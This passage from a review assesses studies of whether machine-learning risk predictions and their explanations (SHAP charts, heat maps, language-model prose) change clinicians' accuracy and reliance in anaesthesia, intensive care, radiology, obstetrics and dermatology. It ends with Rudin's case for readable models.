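The estimate that Prescience could help US anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year depends on this test. It assumes that they now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with Prescience. It also assumes that an anaesthetist managing an airway would use the display as well as a volunteer with no other task.

### Recovery-room hypotension, before and after the model's answer

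Palla and colleagues recruited nine anaesthetists who had more than two years' experience as consultants and were not investigators on the study. Each reviewed the same 192 operations in a web tool that resembled an ordinary anaesthetic record, and estimated the probability of hypotension in the recovery room. The tool then showed the model's predicted risk and the five features that had contributed most to it, and the anaesthetist gave a second estimate.

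With the model's help, the anaesthetists' average AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.74 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.03 to 0.11). The analysis allowed for differences between anaesthetists as well as between cases, so the result is easier to generalise than the one for Prescience. The model alone had an AUROC of 0.82, again higher than that of the anaesthetists with its help.

Most of the changes between the two estimates were small. Palla and colleagues warn that stating a first estimate may have tied participants to it, an effect called anchoring. Researchers who study advice often measure such changes by the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. If an anaesthetist first estimates 20%, the model predicts 60% and she settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 40 points, a weight of 0.25. She might have ended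 closer to 60% if she hadn't first stated 20%. In the study, estimates rose by about 2.5 percentage points on average, but the weight of advice can't be calculated from this average because upward and downward changes cancel out.

The Prescience results are consistent with anchoring. The anaesthetists in that study saw the model's risk estimate before giving any answer. The display closed about 70% of the gap between their unaided AUROC and the model's before surgery, and about 80% during it. In the recovery-room study, the display closed a little under half of the gap. But the two studies also differed in the outcome, the participants and the display, so anchoring is only one possible reason for the difference.

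The design could also have exaggerated the model's effect, because participants always made their second estimate after a second look at the case, and some people improve just by thinking again. The students who judged the wolf and husky classifier before and after seeing LIME could also reconsider their answers. A control group that revised its estimates without any help would have shown how much difference thinking again makes.

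Hypotension occurred in a third of the 192 cases, although the researchers had told the participants that the rate in the training data was 12%. Adding more patients with the outcome does not in itself change an AUROC, but it makes probabilities that are well calibrated for ordinary patients too low. For example, nearly half of the patients with such a predicted risk of 20% would become hypotensive in this sample. The study can therefore show that anaesthetists got better at ranking patients, but not that their probabilities became more accurate.

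Warnings also look more reliable in a sample like this. At the alarm threshold described at the start, about one in three flagged patients becomes hypotensive in ordinary practice, whereas about two in three would in the study sample. Anaesthetists who saw the usual number of false alarms every day might follow the model less than these participants did.

The web tool left out information that anaesthetists normally rely on, including free-text notes and the patient's appearance. Palla and colleagues think this probably made the anaesthetists' predictions worse than they would be in practice. If so, the model also had more room to improve those predictions.

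After the test, participants filled in a questionnaire and four of them gave interviews. They valued the model most when it warned of a risk they had not expected. They doubted it when its prediction differed from their own judgement, and the list of features was little help in deciding which to trust. One had studied the list after such a disagreement and still didn't know "whether to throw out my estimate entirely or just trust the model".

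This is not surprising, because an anaesthetist who sees the type of procedure, the patient's sex and a low diastolic pressure at the top of the list has usually considered all three already. The list shows that the model used them, but not whether it weighed them better than she did. The model's record with similar patients would be more useful for judging that. The same interviewee wanted to know how the researchers had built the model and how much data it was based on.

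Participants also described what they would do with a high predicted risk. One said they would tell the recovery nurse to watch for falling blood pressure and make sure the postoperative orders included fluids. Another said the prediction alone would not be enough to start a conversation about an intensive care bed. The study recorded these intentions but did not observe any treatment.

### Periop ORACLE: a randomised test during real operations

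Periop ORACLE ran the test on patients who were in the operating theatre at the time, rather than on recorded cases. According to *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022), anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis reviewed patients' records during the early part of surgery from a remote room, the Anesthesiology Control Tower. For each patient in the trial, software randomly assigned the clinician to do this review with or without a machine learning display.

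The display showed the probability of each outcome, such as a 4.5% chance of acute kidney injury, and the features that contributed most, with their Shapley values. Clinicians could also open a fact sheet with graphs of the model's accuracy and calibration. The designers left out confidence intervals because most users in focus groups said the intervals would overwhelm them. After the review, the clinician rated the patient's risk of death within 30 days and of kidney injury within seven days on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

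*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the trial's results for 5,071 patients assessed by 89 clinicians. Of these patients, 98 died and 450 had kidney injury, which the paper gives as 2.2% and 11.1%. These percentages imply that only about 4,500 patients were counted for deaths and 4,100 for kidney injury. The protocol excluded from the analysis cases with missing data and, for kidney injury, patients already on dialysis.

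Clinicians who saw the display agreed with the model more closely. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. It is 0 when two sets of ratings agree no more than by chance and 1 when they are identical. Kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.75 for death and from 0.54 to 0.79 for kidney injury, and both differences were much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

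The evidence that the display improved predictions was much weaker. For death, the AUROC was 0.780 without the display and 0.793 with it (P = 0.76). For kidney injury, it was 0.688 without the display and 0.734 with it (P = 0.06).

| Study and outcome | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with risk and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescience, hypoxaemia at any point in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
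| Prescience, hypoxaemia in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Recovery-room hypotension | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Periop ORACLE, death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.91 to 0.94 in earlier patients |
| Periop ORACLE, kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.80 to 0.90 in earlier patients |

The replay studies may have found larger gains partly because their participants had less information without the model. In ORACLE, clinicians in both groups had the full electronic record and live monitoring data. They also predicted different events over a much longer period, so the rows of the table do not give a fair comparison of the displays.

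### Why agreement rose but accuracy may not have

Clinicians who change their predictions to match a model's become more accurate only if the model is right more often than they were in those cases. Suppose they switch to the model's prediction for 100 patients. If the model is right about 60 of them and the clinicians were right about the other 40, they gain 20 correct predictions. If the split is 52 to 48, they gain only four, although their agreement with the model rises by the same amount.

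The trial may also have missed a real improvement. Its planners had set 0.07 as the smallest gain in AUROC that would matter clinically. For death, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.070 to 0.097, so the display could have made predictions substantially worse or better. For kidney injury, it ran from −0.003 to 0.091, which leaves little room for harm but includes a clinically important gain. The paper concludes that machine learning assistance did not improve clinicians' performance, but the trial did not establish whether it did.

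The power calculation optimistically assumed that clinicians with the display would rank patients about as well as the models had in earlier research, with AUROCs of 0.91 for death and 0.82 for kidney injury. If so, 4,500 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.07 for death, and a better chance for kidney injury. But the AUROCs for death were just under 0.8, and with so few deaths an AUROC in that range is harder to estimate precisely than one above 0.9. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.12 for death and about 0.07 for kidney injury. The observed gain for kidney injury was smaller, at 0.046.

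The models may also have predicted less well during the trial than before it. According to the protocol, the first versions had AUROCs of 0.94 for death and 0.80 for kidney injury in patients held back from training. Those patients had surgery between 2012 and 2016, and the hospital had since changed its electronic record system. In February 2022, during the trial, the researchers replaced these models with new ones trained on patients from 2018 to 2020. The new models had AUROCs of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury, again in past patients. Clinicians who did their reviews before the models were replaced therefore saw predictions from models trained on data from the old record system.

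The trial's results suggest such a decline. If a model with an AUROC of 0.90 for kidney injury had kept that performance, clinicians who agreed with it as closely as these did should probably have scored well above 0.734. This evidence is weak because the 0.734 figure covers both versions of the model and depends on how clinicians used the rating scale. The protocol included a plan to report the models' performance in each month of the trial, which is the measurement needed to settle whether performance declined.

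The five-point scale could have contributed, because its labels have no numbers attached and one clinician's "low" can mean the same as another's "average". An anaesthetist might rate every patient one step higher than the model would, then move all her ratings down a step after seeing a few predicted probabilities. She would then agree with the model perfectly, but her patients would be in the same order as before, so her AUROC would not change.

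The scale also hides differences between patients. A model can separate a 1% risk of death from a 3% risk, but a clinician may call both "low". When a patient who dies and one who survives have the same rating, the AUROC counts the pair as half right. With deaths in about one patient in 50, many pairs could be tied, so even a clinician who followed the model faithfully could have a lower AUROC than the model.

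*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* gives a different reason for the small improvement, that the clinicians anchored to their own predictions. Some may have done so, but the rise in agreement suggests that many changed their ratings, especially for kidney injury. They also filled in the form after viewing the display, so unlike the anaesthetists in the recovery-room study, they did not have to state a first estimate. Anchoring may have limited the display's effect, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that closer agreement brought so little measurable improvement.

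Experience with the display may also have improved the unassisted reviews. The trial randomised reviews rather than clinicians, and each clinician did 57 on average, so most would have done reviews both with and without the display. A nurse anaesthetist who had often seen the same laboratory result at the top of the list might have started to check it in every patient, which would have made the two groups of reviews more alike.

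The protocol included one analysis that comes close to measuring appropriate reliance. Fritz and colleagues planned to repeat the main comparison separately for patients whose outcomes the model predicted correctly and those whose outcomes it got wrong. A small average gain could conceal a large benefit when the model was right and considerable harm when it was wrong. Clinicians would also record whether the prediction agreed with their opinion and whether it changed their mind. These results could not show what the Shapley values contributed, however, because every clinician who saw them also saw the predicted probability.

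### TECTONICS and the patients' outcomes

Periop ORACLE was part of a much larger trial, TECTONICS, which tested whether advice from the control tower improves patient outcomes. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* (King, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan. Each day, software randomly assigned every operating room to either tower advice or usual care. Tower staff sent the theatre team a risk assessment and recommendations for individual patients, and contacted the team again if an alert during the operation seemed important.

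*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 71,927 patients who had surgery between July 2019 and January 2023.

| Outcome | Tower advice | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
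| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

None of the four outcomes improved in TECTONICS, which tested a remote advice service that had a model among its tools. This is weak evidence about explanations, because the machine learning forecasts went to the tower staff and not to the theatre teams. The protocol mentions methods for finding which data drove a prediction, and the ORACLE reviews with Shapley values took place within the trial, but the anaesthetist in theatre received advice from a colleague, who might or might not have based it on the model.

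The trial also had limited power to detect a benefit confined to the patients whose care changed. Tower staff reviewed about a third of the patients assigned to receive advice, and in a random sample of contacts, theatre staff followed the recommendations about half the time. If following the advice lowered a patient's risk of kidney injury by a fifth, the risk across the whole group would fall by only about 3% in relative terms (a third of a half of a fifth). The confidence interval for kidney injury, which runs from an 8% fall to a 6% rise, includes an effect of that size.

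Nickel, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of an existing Anesthesia Control Tower (ACT) trial*, compared infections after 8,993 heart bypass, bowel, hysterectomy and joint replacement procedures at the same hospital. Surgical site infections followed 4.0% of procedures in both groups. They point out that the hospital is well resourced and already follows best practice closely, so a second layer of supervision may have added little. A prediction model could also add little in such a hospital, since a warning is less useful where staff already take the precautions it would prompt.

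### Live trials of other warning systems

*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial of a machine learning early warning system that predicts hypotension during surgery from 23 characteristics of the arterial pressure waveform. Patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with hypotension when their anaesthetists had the system, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care.

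*Machine learning augmented interventions in perioperative care*, a systematic review of randomised trials, found that the Hypotension Prediction Index shortened the time patients spent with low blood pressure during surgery. The Nociception Level index, which monitors the body's response to painful stimuli, lowered pain scores after surgery. The review found no significant effect on other clinical outcomes.

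These results show that a prediction can change care when it arrives a few minutes before a problem the anaesthetist knows how to treat. A 30-day risk of death, as in Periop ORACLE, does not indicate a particular treatment. But the hypotension trial compared a warning system with standard care, so the 24.7-minute difference reflects the whole system and cannot be attributed to an explanation.

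## Experiments that separate the explanation from the prediction

Periop ORACLE and the two studies that replayed recorded operations always showed clinicians an explanation with the predicted risk. A 2025 experiment on blood transfusion before surgery showed some predictions without an explanation, as did studies in intensive care, radiology, obstetrics and dermatology. The most useful of these studies also include wrong predictions.

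### How far advice moves an estimate

Several of these experiments measure reliance by the weight of advice, which has this formula:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose an anaesthetist first estimates a 30% risk and the model predicts 70%. The weight then depends on her final estimate:

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Meaning |
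|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.25 | She moved away from the advice |
| 30% | 0 | She ignored it |
| 50% | 0.5 | She went halfway |
| 70% | 1 | She adopted it |
| 80% | 1.25 | She went beyond it |

The weight measures only how far her estimate moved, so it is 0.5 whether the move made her estimate more accurate or less. If patients like this one have the complication 70% of the time, moving to 50% was an improvement, but if they have it 30% of the time, she was right at first and the model misled her.

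An average weight can also hide very different behaviour. The average is 0.5 if ten doctors each move halfway towards the advice, and also if five adopt it completely and five ignore it. The ratio becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice, because a change from 30% to 33% after advice of 31% gives a weight of 3. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), a study of sonographers, therefore excluded cases in which the first estimate was within a week of the model's.

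Clinicians can also shift their judgement without changing what happens to the patient. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which British general practitioners saw a cancer risk prediction. Their inclination to refer the patient changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time.

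### SHAP and a clinical explanation for transfusion advice

The experiment closest to perioperative practice is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). This account is based on its abstract and supplementary tables. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after receiving advice from a decision support system. The advice gave the result only, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each form had six cases, and the researchers varied the order so that practice or tiredness would not favour one form. They compared the forms with a test for repeated measurements on the same people, so each clinician evidently used all three.

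| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, all clinicians (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 | < 0.001 |
| Trust score, surgical departments | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.9 | < 0.001 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Weight of advice, medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Weight of advice, emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |

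Across all 63 clinicians, the subgroup averages imply weights of about 0.50, 0.61 and 0.74. According to the abstract, the clinical explanation increased acceptance compared with both other forms. Clinicians' average agreement that they would like to use the system frequently also rose, from 2.97 to 3.63 and then 4.08 out of 5. They did not find the system more complex when it showed more information, which should reassure designers who worry that a SHAP chart will deter users.

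The surgical departments were an exception. Adding SHAP raised their trust score by 3.9 points but their weight of advice by only 0.02. Taken at face value, surgeons trusted the system more but followed its advice about as much as before. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have concluded that the explanation succeeded.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The averages in the tables are consistent with a surgical group of only 20 clinicians, whose individual weights varied widely. Their weight of advice rose by 0.10 with the clinical explanation, and a study of so few people could easily fail to confirm a real increase of that size. The tables also contain 28 subgroup tests, so we should expect a few surprising results by chance. A significant change in one department and a non-significant change in another don't show that the departments differ, because that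 would take a direct comparison. The result is best read as an example of trust and reliance changing differently, possibly by chance because the group was so small.

The results by seniority are a second reason to avoid simple conclusions about subgroups. Senior staff gave the result alone less weight than residents did (0.34 against 0.51), but both groups gave it a weight of 0.73 when it came with the clinical explanation. The study seems to have included only 11 senior staff.

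Even the overall result could mean either that a written clinical interpretation helps doctors see why the advice suits the patient or that it is just more persuasive. The outcomes in the tables don't measure whether the final decisions were better, so a weight of 0.74 could be good or bad for patients, depending on how often the system was right. The clinical interpretation always accompanied the SHAP chart, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have worked as well without the chart.

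Rago and colleagues give reason to suspect that the words accounted for part of the effect. They showed members of the public and medical students predictions from QCancer, a model that estimates cancer risk, with either a SHAP chart or an Occlusion-1 explanation. Occlusion-1 is a simpler method that resets one feature to a baseline value and reports how much the prediction changes.

Participants said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more than the SHAP chart, but the advantage was clear only when Occlusion-1 was written out, not when both were charts. The written version was also not obviously easier to interpret correctly. For a fictitious woman with a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%, it attributed increases of 30.8% to difficulty swallowing, 28.7% to age, 22.1% to indigestion and smaller amounts to other features. These increases total over 100 points, far more than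 the predicted risk, because each figure counts the same interactions again.

### Deliberately biased models

The transfusion experiment measured whether clinicians followed advice. To test whether they should have followed it, a study must include cases where the advice is wrong, and researchers often leave these out. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only correct advice and acknowledges that errors could have impaired participants' performance. When all the advice is correct, any display that increases agreement must also increase accuracy, whatever it contains.

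*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which the researchers deliberately built errors into a model. The trial took place outside surgery, among hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read cases of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without a model and six with one, using a standard model for three of the six and a systematically biased model for the other three.

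Of the 457 clinicians, 231 saw the predictions alone and 226 saw them with an image-based explanation. Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only (95% confidence interval) | Prediction with explanation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

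The biased predictions did about four times as much harm as the standard predictions did good. On these figures, clinicians would do no better with a model that was biased for one patient in five than with no model.

The explanations made little difference. With the biased model, they recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might have slightly worsened the loss or reversed more than half of it. The trial rules out a full recovery, because clinicians who saw the explanations were still clearly less accurate than they had been on their own.

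This result counts against the argument that explanations let clinicians catch a model's mistakes, because the explanations did expose the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The graduate students who judged the wolf and husky classifier did much better with a similar clue. But snow behind a wolf is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a marked area on the X-ray of a breathless 85-year-old, where a doctor expects to find something wrong.

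A study of surgeons using a sound model found the same small gain from adding an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Only the gain from the prediction was statistically significant. Since the heat map always came last, the extra 0.8 points could be due to practice.

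### Drug doses and doctors' opinions of the explanation

Many perioperative decisions, such as how much fluid or vasopressor to give, have no universally accepted answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to prescribe both for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each doctor saw 16 cases from a pool of 24, under four conditions: no help, the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's recommended doses, and the same recommendation with a simple list of the most important features.

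Because the same patients appeared in every condition, the researchers could compare the doses doctors prescribed with each kind of help to those prescribed with none. The model's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with an explanation. It shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Adding the explanation did not measurably increase the recommendation's effect on prescriptions.

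Trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5 and consultants at 1.97, and several doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. But doctors who found the explanations useful ended no closer to the model's doses than those who didn't. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. This is a problem for much of the field, including the interviews in which surgeons and anaesthetists described what would make them trust a model.

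That conclusion is probably right, although the missing correlation doesn't quite prove it. One doctor might rate an explanation as useful because it revealed a bad reason for the recommendation, and move away from the model's dose, while another might rate it as useful because the reasons were convincing, and move closer. Usefulness ratings could then be uncorrelated with closeness to the model's dose even if every rating was accurate.

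The experiment also provides little evidence about wrong advice, because it had no standard for the right dose. One solution is to ask doctors which recommendations would be dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation in which intensive care physicians examined a mannequin and prescribed for six patients with sepsis. When the researchers piloted the cases on other doctors, 93% of those doctors' judgements matched the researchers' labels of safe or unsafe. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which also used six simulated patients, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the recommendation. Their first prescriptions varied widely even though they had identical information. Physicians who missed more of the unsafe recommendations tended to have started further from the average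 dose, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether clinicians respond to the content of an explanation or only to its presence. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which people shifted further towards advice when it came with an explanation, even a poor one, and the quality of the explanation made no difference to the size of the shift. A clinical version of this test would keep the model's recommendation and replace its reasons with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a small test of this kind, in which researchers shuffled the contributions among the features in ten cases without telling the clinicians. Ten cases are far too few to settle the question, but the method would transfer easily to a SHAP chart for kidney injury. If anaesthetists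 accepted a prediction as readily with shuffled bars as with real ones, they would not be using the information in the chart to judge the prediction.

### Appropriate reliance among sonographers

Nicolson and colleagues tried to measure whether clinicians follow a model when they ought to. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally do this by measuring the head, but the study did not allow that, so the task was unfamiliar despite their skill. Participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart: first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation marked parts of the scan and showed similar-looking parts of training scans.

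An age estimate that is four days out can't be marked simply right or wrong, as a choice between two diagnoses can. The researchers therefore compared the model's estimate with the participant's first estimate. If the model's was closer to the true age, she should move towards it, and otherwise she should not. The invented cases below all concern a fetus whose true age is 200 days.

| First estimate | Model's estimate | Final estimate | Classification |
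|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 190 | 180 | Appropriate reliance |
| 170 | 190 | 170 | Under-reliance |
| 205 | 190 | 205 | Appropriate reliance |
| 205 | 190 | 200 | Over-reliance |

In the last row, the participant ends up exactly right, but the definition still counts her move as a mistake because the model's estimate was worse than her own. The researchers intended this, since they wanted to judge behaviour rather than luck. A drawback is that participants can score well without exercising any judgement. If the model's estimate is better than the participant's in 80% of cases, a participant who always moves towards it will show appropriate reliance in 80% of cases.

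| Measure | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Seeing the model's estimate clearly reduced the participants' error. No change after the explanation was statistically significant, but with ten participants only a large effect would have been. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better to copy its estimates, as in the anaesthesia studies. After seeing the explanations, they were more likely to ignore the model when it was more accurate than they were than to follow it when it was less accurate.

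Participants' stated trust in the algorithm did not increase. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was significant. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly over the same period. These results do not support the expectation that explanation, trust and reliance rise together.

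After the explanations appeared, average error fell for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That participant's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by more than four days. Another went from agreeing with the model about half the time to agreeing almost always, and their error fell substantially. Some of this spread is surely ordinary variation between two sessions, but a display with an average effect near zero could still help some anaesthetists and harm others.

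Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful had tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). This is compatible with the prescribing study, because Nagendran and colleagues compared opinions with closeness to the model, while Nicolson and colleagues compared them with accuracy. The correlation also comes from only ten people and was picked out from many possible correlations, so it is weak evidence for trusting self-reports again.

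### Explanations written by language models

A SHAP chart leaves the clinician to interpret the bars, whereas a language model can write an explanation in prose. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Medicine* published a version in August 2026, according to *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026).

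The researchers trained neural networks to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Participants saw the prediction and the network's confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Because GPT-4V was explaining a different network's diagnosis, its paragraph was an argument for the diagnosis, not an account of how the network reached it. This makes it an extreme case of an explanation that can be plausible without being faithful.

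In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training classified 12 photographs as melanoma or harmless moles. The model was right about ten and wrong about two.

| Display | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
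| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Each row of the table shows more benefit from correct predictions and more harm from incorrect ones than the row above it. The displays made people follow the model more but didn't make them better at judging whether it was right. Written explanations gave the largest overall gain (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the prediction alone), but only because five in six predictions were correct. If the model had been right less than about 58% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, people would have done better without the written explanation.

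In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the condition from a photograph without a list of options. The bare prediction raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians, whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient.

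The evidence for resilience is weaker than it sounds. Unaided, the physicians got only 11.5% of diagnoses right, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy very little. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another scores the same, even if the model's advice caused the switch. The weight of advice, or a count of how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis, would have been more informative. The researchers did find that medical students deferred to the model more than physicians did on the same task, which supports the idea that expertise protects against wrong advice. But they counted people as deferential if they were right only when the model was right, and on a task this hard, some people who ignored the model would also fit that description.

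With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model), so the explanations may have helped them recognize when they were unsure. In the group with written explanations, the share of physicians who deferred completely to the model rose by 19 percentage points when they saw its answer before forming their own. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. If a hospital introduces such a display, asking for the clinician's view first, as the recovery-room study did, might limit deference but anchor clinicians somewhat to their initial view.

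The strongest result in favour of written explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues assigned 101 American radiologists to one of four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group had no help. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no justification, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

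Part of the 7.2-point difference may come from better predictions rather than from the explanation, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and its explanation were correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong, participants' accuracy was 94% with the reasoning and 90% without it, and the difference was no longer significant. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where help mattered most. Both checks are reasonable, but the size of the explanation's own effect remains uncertain.

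The paper attributes the benefit to radiologists spotting errors in the reasoning, but its figures on wrong diagnoses only partly fit that account. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the list of five 80.0% of the time. They followed the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time when it was wrong. The step-by-step reasoning therefore did no visible harm, but it was no better than the plain diagnosis at exposing mistakes. The list may have done harm by appearing to cover every possibility.

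*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people tell a model's correct advice from its incorrect advice, across several ways of presenting that advice. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which would take someone from 60% correct to roughly 63%. The effect only just reached statistical significance and was no different for correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart.

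### What reviews find about trust

Gambetti and colleagues concluded from the evaluations they reviewed that explanations generally improve clinicians' trust and their confidence in a diagnosis. They also found that explanations often increase mental effort and don't match the way clinicians reason. The evaluations typically included fewer than 25 clinicians.

Individual comparisons are more mixed than "generally" suggests. Among the earlier studies that Rago and colleagues list, interactive explanations raised health professionals' trust and the accuracy of their decisions. However, a chart of feature contributions did not raise general practitioners' trust in QCancer, and there was no evidence that similar charts raised trust in predictions of COVID-19 risk, even though users found them easy to interpret. Including the transfusion experiment and the sonographer study, trust rose in two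 of five studies, showed no clear change in three and did not fall significantly in any. The five studies were not sampled systematically, so they can't be used to estimate how often explanations raise trust, but they show that an increase is not guaranteed.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes the stronger claim that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, without necessarily improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. Most of the experiments described here are consistent with the second part of this claim. The first part goes too far, since neither the intensive care doctors nor the sonographers relied measurably more on the model when they saw its explanations.

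Study quality limits all of these generalisations. In the review of medical imaging that includes the neurosurgeons, only eight studies, or 15.7% of those assessed, were rated at low risk of bias. The study rated most rigorous in that review randomly assigned 118 people, none of them clinicians, to three kinds of explanation and found clear differences in understanding, trust and satisfaction.

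## Simpler models, validation and legal requirements

Clinicians can base their trust in a model on post hoc explanations, on reading the model directly if it is simple enough, or on tests of its predictions. Reading a regression shows exactly how it turns a patient's data into a risk, while a SHAP or LIME chart gives only a partial account of how a model works. Of the three, only testing shows how accurate the predictions are, but it does not show how the model reached them.

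### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where decisions have serious consequences, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining ones they can't. Her main premises are these:

1. An explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
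2. Users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
3. Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. A saliency map can highlight the same parts of a photograph as evidence for a husky and for a flute.
4. A black box is hard to combine with information it doesn't use, and a complicated one gives people more chances to enter data wrongly.
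5. A readable model is often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful measurements in a table.

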